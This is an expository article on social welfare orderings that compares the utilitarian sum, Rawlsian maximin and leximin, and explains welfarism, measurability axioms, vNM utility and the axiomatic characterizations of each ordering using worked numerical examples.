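# Utilitarian and Rawlsian maximin welfare orderings, and Harsanyi's weighted-utilitarian representation

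## Utility profiles and what is needed to rank them

A social welfare ordering ranks the situations a society could be in by how well off its members would be in each. Economists and philosophers use such orderings to compare policies that help some people and hurt others. The two most discussed are the utilitarian ordering, which ranks situations by the sum of people's utilities, and the maximin ordering, which ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person and is also called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Defenders of the sum often appeal to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from standard axioms for choice under risk and a condition of respect for unanimity. The debate relies on a few definitions and axioms, and some of the disagreement is about these.

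A utility profile x = (x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) gives the utility of each of n people in one social outcome, so x₂ is how well off person 2 is in that outcome. Utility means well-being in a broad sense. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, measure it over a whole life and include pleasure, health, autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships. They keep it apart from what a person happens to prefer, since people can be altruistic or badly informed. (Many authors reserve "profile" for a list of utility functions, one per person, that covers every outcome at once. They call the list of numbers for a single outcome a utility vector.)

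Three profiles for a society of three people will serve as running examples:

- A = (5, 5, 5)
- B = (3, 6, 12)
- C = (3, 3, 20)

If we move from A to B, person 1 loses two units of utility, person 2 gains one, and person 3 gains seven. If we move from B to C, person 2 loses three units and person 3 gains eight.

A social welfare ordering is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any profiles x and y, either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x (if both hold, they are equally good). Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Completeness is a demanding requirement. The rule "x is better than y when everyone has more utility in x" is transitive, but it doesn't rank any two of A, B and C, because moving from one to another always makes somebody worse off.

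A social welfare function W represents an ordering if W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Only the order of its values matters, so 2W and W³ represent the same ordering. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same term for a rule that turns people's rankings of outcomes into a social ranking.

### Welfarism

Ranking outcomes by their utility profiles assumes welfarism, the view that only people's utilities matter to the ranking. Liberty and a clean environment then count only through their effects on people's well-being.

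Welfarism follows from three conditions that look weaker. They apply to a rule that takes in everyone's utility for every outcome and ranks the outcomes. The rule must work for every possible assignment of utilities, it must treat two outcomes as equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both (Pareto indifference), and its ranking of two outcomes must depend only on the utilities in those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). If there are at least three outcomes, any rule that meets these conditions always ranks outcomes by applying the same ordering to their utility profiles. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this the welfarism theorem.

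A town of two people illustrates the proof. Under one assignment of utilities, a library gives (4, 7), a road gives (6, 2), and the rule ranks the library above the road. Under a second, a park gives (4, 7) and the road again gives (6, 2). Under a third, the library and the park both give (4, 7) and the road gives (6, 2). By independence, the library still ranks above the road under the third assignment. By Pareto indifference, the park is as good as the library there, so it ranks above the road too. By independence again, the park also ranks above the road under the second assignment. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on whether the option that gives (4, 7) is a library or a park. The same argument shows that the road can be replaced with any other option that gives (6, 2).

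Pareto indifference contains most of the ethical content. Blackorby and Bossert defend it with the philosopher Robert Goodin's suggestion that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person, since otherwise society risks empty gestures that benefit nobody. Someone who thinks a rights violation is bad even when it leaves no one worse off will reject Pareto indifference. The usual reply is to broaden well-being to include things like autonomy, which makes welfarism easier to accept but utility harder to measure. Blackorby and colleagues report a separate criticism, that society owes people opportunities for well-being and that people are responsible for what they make of those opportunities.

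### Conditions on the ranking

Pareto indifference holds automatically when only profiles are ranked. If the library and the park both give (4, 7), they have the same profile, and every profile is as good as itself. The condition does restrict how lotteries can be ranked.

Weak Pareto requires that a profile be socially better if it is better for everyone, so (5, 8) beats (4, 7). It does not determine how (4, 8) compares with (4, 7), since person 1 gains nothing. Strong Pareto requires that a profile be socially better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, so (4, 8) beats (4, 7).

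Anonymity requires that swapping which person has which utility leave the social ranking unchanged, so (4, 7) and (7, 4) are equally good. This excludes a dictatorship of person 1, under which (7, 4) would rank higher. The Pareto conditions alone do not rank (7, 5) against (4, 7), but adding anonymity makes (7, 5) better, because (7, 5) beats (7, 4) by strong Pareto and (7, 4) is as good as (4, 7). These conditions still do not rank any pair among A, B and C, because even when people are ordered from worst-off to best-off, each profile has a higher utility than each of the others at some position and a lower one at another.

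Continuity requires that small changes in utility do not cause jumps in the ranking. More exactly, if a sequence of profiles approaches x and every member of it is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y, and the same holds with "at most as good". A rule that ranks profiles by person 1's utility and uses person 2's only to break ties violates continuity. It ranks (4.1, 0), (4.01, 0), (4.001, 0) and so on above (4, 7), but it ranks (4, 0), the profile they approach, below (4, 7). Blackorby and Bossert describe continuity as a regularity condition, but it can exclude rules that give one person or position strict priority and use the others only to break ties.

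Together, continuity and weak Pareto guarantee that a social welfare function exists. Blackorby and colleagues prove this by finding, for each profile, a perfectly equal profile that is just as good. For example, the two conditions imply that B is at least as good as (3, 3, 3) and at most as good as (12, 12, 12). By continuity, some equal profile with a common level between 3 and 12 is exactly as good as B. By weak Pareto, there is only one, since any higher equal profile is better for everyone. This common level is B's "representative utility", and ranking profiles by their representative utilities reproduces the original ordering. A's representative utility is 5 whatever the ordering, so the dispute about B and C is only over where B's lies between 3 and 12 and where C's lies between 3 and 20.

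### Which changes of scale leave the ranking alone

A utility is a number that stands for a level of well-being. If two sets of utilities carry the same information about people's lives, a social ranking should presumably be the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares this to measuring lengths in centimetres and in inches. We can therefore describe what people can know about each other's well-being by listing the changes of scale that lose no information. Four classes of these changes matter most, and the table applies one example of each to A and B.

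| Permitted change of scale | Example | A becomes | B becomes | Comparable between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common increasing transformation | Replace every utility t by 2^t | (32, 32, 32) | (8, 64, 4096) | Levels |
| Common unit, separate zeros | Add 10 to person 1 only | (15, 5, 5) | (13, 6, 12) | Differences |
| Common unit and common zero | Double everything, then add 10 | (20, 20, 20) | (16, 22, 34) | Levels and differences |
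| Separate units and zeros | Multiply person 1 by 10 | (50, 5, 5) | (30, 6, 12) | Neither |

In the first row, person 1 is still the worst off in B, but the comparison of gains and losses is reversed. Person 1's loss from A to B was larger than person 2's gain in the original numbers (2 against 1) and is smaller on the new scale (24 against 32). In the second row, the gains and losses stay at 2, 1 and 7, but person 1 goes from worst off in B to best off. The third row preserves both kinds of comparison but changes the ratio of levels, since person 3 had four times person 1's utility in B and now has about twice. In the last row, person 1 becomes the best off in B and loses 20 while person 3 gains 7, so no comparison between people is preserved.

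*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) turned each class of changes to the utilities into an axiom on the ranking. The more changes an axiom permits, the less information the ranking can use, and the fewer orderings satisfy the axiom. Maximin uses only utility levels, and the utilitarian ordering uses only utility differences.

Without comparisons of utility between people, almost no orderings remain. Suppose an anonymous ordering of two-person profiles stays the same under separate changes to each person's unit and zero. By anonymity, (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2). Double person 1's utilities and replace each of person 2's utilities t by t/2 + 1. Then (4, 1) must be as good as (0, 2), and so, by transitivity, as good as (2, 0). This contradicts weak Pareto, because both people are better off in (4, 1). Without anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity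 leave only orderings that follow a single person, as Blackorby and Bossert set out. This is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow assumed that each person's utilities give only an order, and the economist Amartya Sen showed that also measuring differences within each person's life does not avoid the impossibility. Ranking two profiles uses only two numbers per person, and a change of unit and zero can match the effect of any increasing transformation on two numbers.

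Whether utility can be compared between people depends on what utility is. If it is felt pleasure, comparisons are hard to justify because each person feels only their own. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, one could set everyone's best outcome at the same level, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a modest person content with cheap food would then count as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies.

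Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, objects to inferring the axioms from how welfare is measured. Doubling every number in a profile can describe the same lives in a smaller unit, or it can describe lives that really are twice as good. The axioms do not distinguish the two cases, though only the first is a change of notation. Nebel rebuilds the theory with welfare levels themselves in place of numbers and gives an ordering that uses only comparisons of levels but still violates the first class's axiom. It ranks by how many people are above some fixed level, then breaks ties by the worst-off person, the next worst-off, and so on. The objection looks sound, but it does not refute the axioms, and Nebel grants that a theory that satisfies them is preferable, other things equal. If the objection is right, the axioms are substantive assumptions about which rankings are reasonable, and ignorance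 about scales is not enough to establish them.

### Lotteries and vNM utility

A lottery assigns a probability to each of several consequences. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its consequences, of utility times probability. A person's vNM utility function, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is one whose expected value ranks lotteries in the order the person prefers them.

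The utility numbers come from the person's own attitudes to risk. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) builds the scale using bananas, coconuts and strawberries, and the same method works for money. Suppose $100 has utility 0 and $300 has utility 1. The utility of $200 is then the probability *p* at which the person likes $200 for certain exactly as much as a gamble that gives $300 with probability *p* and $100 otherwise. Suppose *p* is 0.6. If this gamble replaces the $200 in L, the total chance of $300 becomes 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, with $100 otherwise, so L has utility 0.42. The expected-utility formula gives the same number: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42.

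Replacing the $200 with an equally good gamble was justified only by independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change their ranking. In symbols, for lotteries p, q and r and any a with 0 < a ≤ 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when ap + (1 − a)r is at least as good as aq + (1 − a)r. The person above prefers $200 for certain to L (0.6 against 0.42). Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the person gets the chosen option (heads) or $100 (tails). By independence, the person must still prefer "$200 on heads" to "L on heads", and the expected utilities, 0.3 and 0.21, give the same ranking. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* interprets the axiom as a kind of consistency over time, in that the person would not want to change the choice once the coin has landed.

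Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries have a vNM utility function if and only if they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. Continuity here concerns probabilities. If p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, including the uniqueness of the function, which matters a good deal for social rankings. Two functions u and v represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when v = au + b for some a > 0, so the function is unique up to the choice of unit and zero. With v = 50u + 10, the three sums of money get 10, 40 and 60, L gets 31, and no preference changes. Taking square roots of the original utilities also keeps the order of the three sums, but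 $200 then gets about 0.77, while the gamble that was just as good still gets 0.6.

The Pareto conditions also apply to lotteries. Pareto indifference then requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) states Harsanyi's result using this form of the condition. But each person's vNM scale still has its own unit and zero, and even complete preferences over lotteries do not determine how a unit on one person's scale compares with a unit on another's.

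## How the sum and the minimum rank profiles

### The utilitarian ordering

The utilitarian ordering ranks profiles by the sum of their utilities, W(x) = x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ. The sums for A, B and C are 15, 21 and 26, so C ranks first, B second and A third. Gains and losses alone give the same ranking, since the net gain is six units from A to B and five from B to C.

Profiles with the same sum are equally good, no matter who has the utility, so A ties with (0, 0, 15). For two people, the profiles as good as (5, 5) lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 10, which has slope −1. One unit for person 1 is therefore always worth one unit for person 2, whether they are at (5, 5) or (1, 9).

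Blackorby and colleagues point out that this indifference to the distribution of utility doesn't extend to the distribution of money. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. Incomes of $100,000 and $4,000 then give utilities of 10 and 2, which add up to 12. If the two people share the same money equally, each has a utility of about 7.2, and the sum rises to about 14.4. Equal incomes maximize the sum because an extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is, and because both people have the same utility function. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since people differ in how much utility they get from the same income.

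The average is the sum divided by n, so the two rank all profiles the same way when n is fixed. The averages of A, B and C (5, 7 and about 8.7) are also their representative utilities under this ordering. The two rules can rank profiles differently when the number of people changes. If a fourth person with utility 1 joins A, the sum rises from 15 to 16 and the average falls from 5 to 4. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects that under the sum, population growth counts as an improvement without limit, provided that the average falls slowly enough. For example, a billion people with utility 0.1 each have a larger total than ten million people with utility 5 each. Rawls therefore treats the average as the more plausible form of utilitarianism.

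### The maximin ordering

The maximin ordering ranks profiles by their lowest entry, W(x) = min(x₁, ..., xₙ). The lowest entries of A, B and C are 5, 3 and 3, so A is best and B ties with C. It makes no difference that person 2 has twice as much in B as in C, or that person 3 has eight units more in C.

With two people, maximin ranks a profile equal to (4, 4) if its lower utility is 4, as in (4, 9), (4, 100) and (7, 4). On a graph, these profiles form an L whose corner is on the 45° line, where both people have the same utility. At the corner, a gain to only one person is no improvement. At (4, 9), a gain to only person 2 is no improvement either, but any gain to person 1 is an improvement as long as person 2 stays above 4, so (4.1, 4.1) is better than (4, 9). Rawls also graphs a less egalitarian view, which he grants may seem more plausible at first. Its indifference curves are smooth and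 bend towards the origin, so benefits to a person count for less as that person gets further ahead, but they always count for something.

Because the sum uses only differences in utility and the minimum uses only levels, a change of scale can alter one ranking without altering the other. If we add 10 to person 1's utility in every profile, the sum still ranks C above B above A, but the lowest utilities become 5 in A, 6 in B and 3 in C, so maximin puts B first. If we instead replace every original utility with its logarithm, the maximin ranking stays the same, but the sum now ranks B above C above A. This is because sums of logarithms have the same order as the products of the original utilities, which are 125 for A, 216 for B and 180 for C.

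Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, counts it as an advantage of maximin that we only need to know who is worse off than whom. He adds that somebody still has to explain what makes one person worse off than another. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, reports that Sen contrasted the two rules in 1974 by considering a transfer of income from one person to another. The sum ranks the transfer as an improvement if the recipient gains more than the giver loses, and maximin does so if the recipient is the worst-off person and the giver is better off. Sen objected that each rule ignores half of the relevant information.

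Maximin satisfies weak Pareto. If everyone is better off in x than in y, then the person worst off in x has more utility there than in y, where they have at least the minimum of y. The minimum of x is therefore higher. But maximin violates strong Pareto, because it ranks B and (3, 3, 3) equally even though B is better for two people and worse for nobody. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, study the sum and the minimum as rules for choosing from a menu, and under both rules an option that is best for everyone is always among those chosen. Because maximin violates strong Pareto, it can also choose an option that is worse than that one for some people and better for nobody.

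### Leximin

The leximin ordering fixes this. It compares the worst-off people in two profiles and, if they tie, the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Two profiles are equally good only if they match at every position. B is 3, 6, 12 and C is 3, 3, 20 when sorted from lowest to highest. They tie at the first position and B is higher at the second, so B ranks above C. Leximin therefore ranks A above B above C, the reverse of the utilitarian ranking.

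Leximin is not continuous. The profiles (3.1, 3.1, 20), (3.01, 3.01, 20), (3.001, 3.001, 20) and so on approach C, and each beats B because its minimum is above 3, but C itself loses to B. Each profile in the sequence also beats C, as strong Pareto requires, since two people are better off and nobody is worse off. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto in general: if x is better than y for someone and worse for no one, then x is at least as high as y at every position and higher at one or more, so x wins at the first position where they differ.

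B has no representative utility under leximin. The equal profile (3, 3, 3) is worse than B, and any equal profile at a higher level is better, so no equal profile is exactly as good as B. No social welfare function represents leximin at all. Suppose that W did, for two people. For every real number t, W(t, t + 2) would have to exceed W(t, t + 1), which leaves a gap between the two values. The gaps for different values of t could not overlap, because a profile with a higher minimum always ranks above one with a lower minimum. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

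### Small losses and large numbers

Suppose that one person has utility 3 and a million others have 5. A reform would lower the one person to 2.99 and raise everyone else to 10. The sum would rise by almost five million, but maximin and leximin both rank the status quo higher, and would still do so if the others gained a thousand times as much. Most people would find this hard to accept. The sum gives an equally awkward ranking when a different reform lowers the one person from 3 to 0 and raises each of the others by 0.00001. The gains total 10 and the loss is 3, so the sum ranks the reform higher, although none of the million would notice the benefit.

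Sen distinguishes two things that leximin ignores: how much people gain or lose, and how many people do. Leximin ranks (2, 3) above (1, 10) just as it ranks (2, 3) above (1, 4). It also gives the worst-off person priority whether one person or a billion would lose as a result. A compromise would give a worse-off person priority over any one better-off person, but not necessarily over several. Sen reports that this compromise implies full leximin if the rule must work for all utilities and compare two outcomes using only the utilities in those two, which are conditions behind welfarism.

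A chain of profiles shows why. Moving from (1, 10, 10) to (1.5, 5, 10) helps the worst-off person at the expense of one better-off person, so the compromise counts it as an improvement. Moving from there to (2, 5, 5) does the same at the expense of the other better-off person. By transitivity, (2, 5, 5) is better than (1, 10, 10), so a gain of one unit to one person outweighs losses of five units to each of two others. With enough steps, the same gain could outweigh losses to a million people. So anyone who thinks the number of losers matters must also let the size of gains and losses matter, even in a conflict between two people.

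In Arrow's medical example, some treatments could keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduced everyone else to poverty, and maximin would apparently require them. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argues more generally that maximin would require us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone with good health, talent or a decent income. He later warned that such a policy could start a civil war. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, reply that economists have often used maximin to work out the best income tax without reaching extreme results. If taxes on productive people are so high that they work much less, less money is left for the poor. This reply works for income tax, but Fleurbaey and colleagues concede that it leaves open what maximin would imply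 for other policies.

### People who get more out of the same resources

The sum and the minimum can also rank allocations of a scarce resource differently. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, consider two patients and one ventilator, which multiplies the survival chances of whoever gets it by a fixed factor. Suppose the chances are 20% and 50% without it and the factor is 1.5. The chances become 30% and 50% if the weaker patient gets the ventilator, and 20% and 75% if the stronger one does. If we treat survival chances as utilities, the sum is higher when the stronger patient gets it (95 against 80), and the minimum is higher when the weaker patient does (30 against 20). Echenique and colleagues note that doctors often put the sickest first in normal times, but that crisis guidelines such as New York's, from 2015, give ventilators to the patients they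 are most likely to save.

In Sen's version, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. For example, suppose they have $100,000 to share. The disabled person's utility is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars, and the pleasure-wizard's is twice the square root of theirs.

| Division | Incomes ($ thousands) | Utilities | Sum | Minimum |
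|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | (20, 80) | (4.5, 17.9) | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Equal incomes | (50, 50) | (7.1, 14.1) | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Largest minimum | (80, 20) | (8.9, 8.9) | 17.9 | 8.9 |

At equal incomes, an extra dollar gives the pleasure-wizard twice as much utility, so the sum keeps rising as money moves that way until the pleasure-wizard has four times the disabled person's income. The disabled person then has less income, as well as getting less utility from any given income. Sen notes that a disabled person might instead get more utility than others from an extra dollar, because it pays for something urgent, and the sum would then direct more money to that person. The problem arises when someone is worse off and also gains less from extra money. To object to the sum in that case, it is enough to think that being worse off gives a person some claim of their own, even if that claim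 doesn't always win.

Arrow points out that maximin has the reverse problem. If the worst-off person is someone who gets little pleasure from anything, that person determines the whole distribution while gaining hardly anything from it. Suppose the first person in the table gets only a tenth of the utility that the second gets from the same income. Maximizing the minimum then means giving the first person about $99,000 of the $100,000. Compared with equal incomes, this raises the first person's utility from 1.4 to 2 and cuts the second person's from 14.1 to 2.

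### What Rawls proposed

Rawls proposed principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions, rather than a ranking of all utility profiles by their minimum. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defends two such principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that everyone can have together, such as the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. The requirement to benefit the least advantaged, called the difference principle, ranks below the others, so a society may not give up basic liberties or fair opportunity to make its poorest members richer.

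In the difference principle, Rawls measures advantage by primary goods, which people can be presumed to want whatever else they want. The main ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. An index of these goods describes what a representative member of a social group can expect over a lifetime. Rawls suggests roughly defining the least advantaged group as either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth.

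Suppose a society has nine unskilled workers for every entrepreneur and can choose among three economic systems. Under strict equality, everyone has an index of 10. Some incentives for entrepreneurs raise production and give workers 14 and entrepreneurs 30. Stronger incentives give workers 13 and entrepreneurs 60. The middle system is best under the difference principle, because the entrepreneurs' advantage there raises what the workers can expect, and any further advantage lowers it. If we treat the index as utility, the averages are 10, 15.6 and 17.7, so a utilitarian would choose the most unequal system. Calculating the average requires knowing the relative sizes of the groups, whereas applying the difference principle only requires knowing which group is worst off.

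Rawls also states a "lexical difference principle", which is leximin for representative groups, but he expected that real institutions would never need its tie-breaks. He avoided the word "maximin" in the book because it already named a rule for choice under uncertainty. He later gave in to common usage and, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974), defended a "maximin equity criterion", which he insisted was very different from the rule for uncertainty.

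### From primary goods to utilities

Economists replaced the index of primary goods with utility almost at once. Gilardone traces Sen's part in this to 1968, when Sen, Rawls and Arrow taught a course on social justice together at Harvard. Sen was looking for ways to compare utilities between people, and he could use a rule about the worst-off person to show what could be done with comparisons of levels. In a 1974 paper on dividing a cake, he presented "maximise the welfare of the worst-off person" as Rawls's rule. Arrow's 1973 review likewise gives Rawls's conclusion as maximising the lowest uᵢ. Sen acknowledged the difference in his 1979 lecture, remarking that the utility version is often attributed to Rawls, though not by Rawls himself.

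Translating Rawls's theory into the maximin ordering made it possible to compare it with utilitarianism within one theory, which is why the ordering is so widely studied. But the translation leaves out much of what Rawls defended, most importantly the priority of liberty. A utility profile records how well off people are, but not why. If the poorest people in a society lost the vote but got enough extra income to be better off overall, the minimum would rise and the maximin ordering would rank the change as an improvement, even though Rawls's principles rule it out.

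The maximin ordering also replaces the least advantaged group with the worst-off individual. An unskilled worker with a rare illness may have far less utility than other unskilled workers, and the maximin ordering would then rank the society by that one person's utility. The difference principle depends on what unskilled workers in general can expect. Rawls says explicitly that it does not apply to distributing goods among particular, known people, so he did not mean it to settle the cases of Sen's cake and the $100,000 in the table.

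Replacing primary goods with utility changes who has a claim to more. Under the utility version, people who need champagne and caviar to reach an ordinary level of satisfaction should get more income. Rawls avoids this by holding people responsible for their own aims and tastes. But this also makes the difference principle insensitive to disability, which Sen considers a serious fault. In the table's example, the principle would give the disabled person exactly half. Arrow mentions haemophiliacs, who at the time needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If equal income doesn't make them equal to others, health must be added to the list of primary goods, and someone must decide how much income a given amount of health is worth. Arrow thinks this is in principle as difficult as comparing utilities. Rawls set such cases aside by assuming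 that everyone's needs fall within a normal range. The utility version seems better here, because it at least counts the disabled person as worse off.

Finally, Rawls meant his principle for choosing among workable institutions, whereas the maximin ordering ranks every conceivable profile. Rawls considers the objection that it seems absurd for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answers that such choices do not arise, because with equal liberties, open careers and a competitive economy, the better-off can gain a lot only in ways that also do a good deal for the worst-off. Arrow objected that a government can easily help the rich and hurt the poor by cutting the top rate of income tax and welfare payments at the same time. He added that if everyone's fortunes did rise and fall together, maximizing the sum and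 maximizing the minimum would lead to the same policies. Even if Rawls is right about institutions, his answer does not defend the maximin ordering, because a complete ordering has to rank the billion dollars against the penny whether or not any society will face the choice.

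## The axioms that single out each ordering

The sum, maximin and leximin all satisfy weak Pareto and anonymity, so an argument for one over the others needs further axioms. Economists have found several short lists of axioms, each satisfied by only one ordering. In the best-known pair, an axiom about how the ranking may compare people's welfare separates the sum from leximin.

### The sum from comparisons of differences

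In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the utilitarian ordering is the only one that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and "separate zeros". The last axiom permits a common unit with a separate zero for each person, so the ranking can depend on differences in utility but not on levels. Blackorby and colleagues show that the theorem still holds with weak Pareto in place of strong Pareto, and with only the part of separate zeros about adding a different constant to each person's utilities.

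For two people, we need to prove that (m + d, m − d) is exactly as good as (m, m). Suppose it were better. Adding −d to person 1's utility and d to person 2's in both profiles turns (m + d, m − d) into (m, m), and (m, m) into (m − d, m + d). By separate zeros, this doesn't change the ranking, so (m, m) is better than (m − d, m + d). By anonymity, (m − d, m + d) is as good as (m + d, m − d). So (m, m) is better than (m + d, m − d), which contradicts what we supposed. Supposing that (m + d, m − d) is worse leads to a contradiction by the same steps, so the two profiles must be equally good.

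Every two-person profile has the form (m + d, m − d), where m is the average. Each profile is therefore as good as the equal profile (m, m), and weak Pareto ranks equal profiles with a higher m above those with a lower m.

For larger societies, d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted an argument that the mathematician John Milnor had used for decisions under uncertainty, with people in place of possible states of the world. To compare two profiles with the same sum, sort each from lowest to highest, subtract the smaller of the two numbers at each position from both, and repeat. For B = (3, 6, 12) and the equal profile with the same sum, this gives:

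| Step | B | Equal profile |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 6, 12) | (7, 7, 7) |
| Subtract 3, 6 and 7 | (0, 0, 5) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

By anonymity, sorting doesn't change how the two profiles compare, and by separate zeros, neither does subtracting. The profiles end up identical, so B must be exactly as good as (7, 7, 7). If the sums differ, as with C (26) and B (21), we can take 5/3 from everyone in C. The result sums to 21, so it is as good as B, and everyone is better off in C than in the result.

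d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, show that without anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and separate zeros imply ranking alternatives by a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal.

### The sum from continuity and separability

Someone who can compare welfare levels as well as differences has no obvious reason to require that the ranking stay the same when each person's zero shifts separately. A weaker axiom, full comparability, requires the ranking to stay the same only when everyone's unit and zero change in the same way. The sum, maximin and leximin all satisfy it. In 1978, the economist Eric Maskin proved that with at least three people, the sum is the only ordering that satisfies full comparability, strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and separability.

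Separability requires that the ranking of two profiles not depend on the utilities of people who are equally well off in both. If (2, 5, 9) is better than (1, 7, 9), then (2, 5, 0) must also be better than (1, 7, 0), because person 3's utility is the same within each pair. The sum and leximin satisfy separability. Maximin violates it, because it ranks (5, 5, 10) above (4, 6, 10) but ranks (5, 5, 1) and (4, 6, 1) equally.

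d'Aspremont and Gevers thought it would be unreasonable for people with nothing at stake to influence the choice. Blackorby and colleagues give an argument that starts from a narrower condition, which says only that we may ignore people whose lives are already over and whom our choice can't affect. Few people would want to know how well off the ancient Romans were before choosing a pension policy. If the ranking also depends only on lifetime utilities, and not on when people live, full separability follows. We can imagine moving the lives of all the unaffected people into the past without changing the ranking, and then ignore them as we ignore the Romans.

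Maskin first proves that continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability imply ranking alternatives by the sum of transformed utilities, g(x₁) + g(x₂) + ... + g(xₙ), where g is continuous and increasing. If g is the square root, for example, an extra unit of utility counts for more when it goes to someone with less utility. He then proves that full comparability makes g a straight line, so the ranking is by the ordinary sum of utilities.

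Two examples show how other functions fail. With the square root, (1, 9) is as good as (4, 4), since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. If we add 7 to every utility, the totals become about 6.8 for (8, 16) and 6.6 for (11, 11), so the profiles are no longer tied. With g(t) = −2^(−t), adding the same number to every utility preserves ties, but doubling every utility can break them. The profiles (1, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2) both have a total of −0.75, but (2, 6, 6) has about −0.28 and (4, 4, 4) about −0.19. The full proof shows that only linear and exponential functions preserve ties when we add a constant to every utility, and that exponentials fail when the unit changes.

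This second stage assumes that the zero of utility is arbitrary. If zero marked something real, such as the point below which a life is not worth living, someone who favoured the square root could reasonably let the ranking change when everyone gains 7.

### Hammond equity and leximin

The economist Peter Hammond proposed an axiom, called Hammond equity, that favours the worse-off directly. It applies to changes that help the worse-off of two people and hurt the better-off one, without leaving the second person below the first or affecting anyone else. The axiom requires that such a change not make society worse. For example, (2, 5) must be no worse than (1, 10), and (1.01, 1.02) must be no worse than (1, 1000).

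In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers call Hammond equity controversial because it puts no limit on how much the better-off person may lose for each unit the worse-off person gains. They contrast it with the Pigou–Dalton principle, a milder axiom that applies only when one person gains exactly what the other loses. The utilitarian sum satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, since such transfers leave it unchanged, but it violates Hammond equity.

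If we add strong Pareto, the change from (1, 10) to (2, 5) becomes a strict improvement, because Hammond equity implies that (1.5, 5) is at least as good as (1, 10), and strong Pareto implies that (2, 5) is better than (1.5, 5).

Strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity together leave only leximin. Hammond supplied the argument in 1976, and d'Aspremont and Gevers used it in their own paper the following year. To see how it works, take B = (3, 6, 12) and A = (5, 5, 5), and go from B to A in three steps:

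1. From (3, 6, 12) to (3.5, 6, 5), person 1 gains and person 3 loses.
2. From (3.5, 6, 5) to (4, 5, 5), person 1 gains and person 2 loses.
3. From (4, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 5), person 1 gains and nobody loses.

Hammond equity justifies the first two steps and strong Pareto the third, so A is better than B. The same method works whenever leximin ranks one profile above another. Anonymity lets us sort both profiles from worst-off to best-off. Starting from the lower-ranked profile, we raise the person at the first position where the two profiles differ in small steps, while lowering, one by one, the people in higher positions who have to lose. Strong Pareto justifies the remaining gains. This proof uses no axiom about scales of measurement.

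d'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They required the ranking to stay the same under any common increasing transformation of utilities, which lets it use levels but not differences, and added strong Pareto, anonymity and separability. Consider a conflict between two people, such as (2, 5) against (1, 10). By separability, we can ignore everybody else. The four utilities in increasing order are 1, 2, 5 and 10, and some increasing transformation turns them into any other four numbers in increasing order, such as 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1000. The ranking must therefore settle all conflicts of this kind in the same way. It can't treat them all as ties, because then (2, 5) and (1.5, 5) would both be as good as (1, 10), and so as good as each other, which violates strong Pareto. Either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does.

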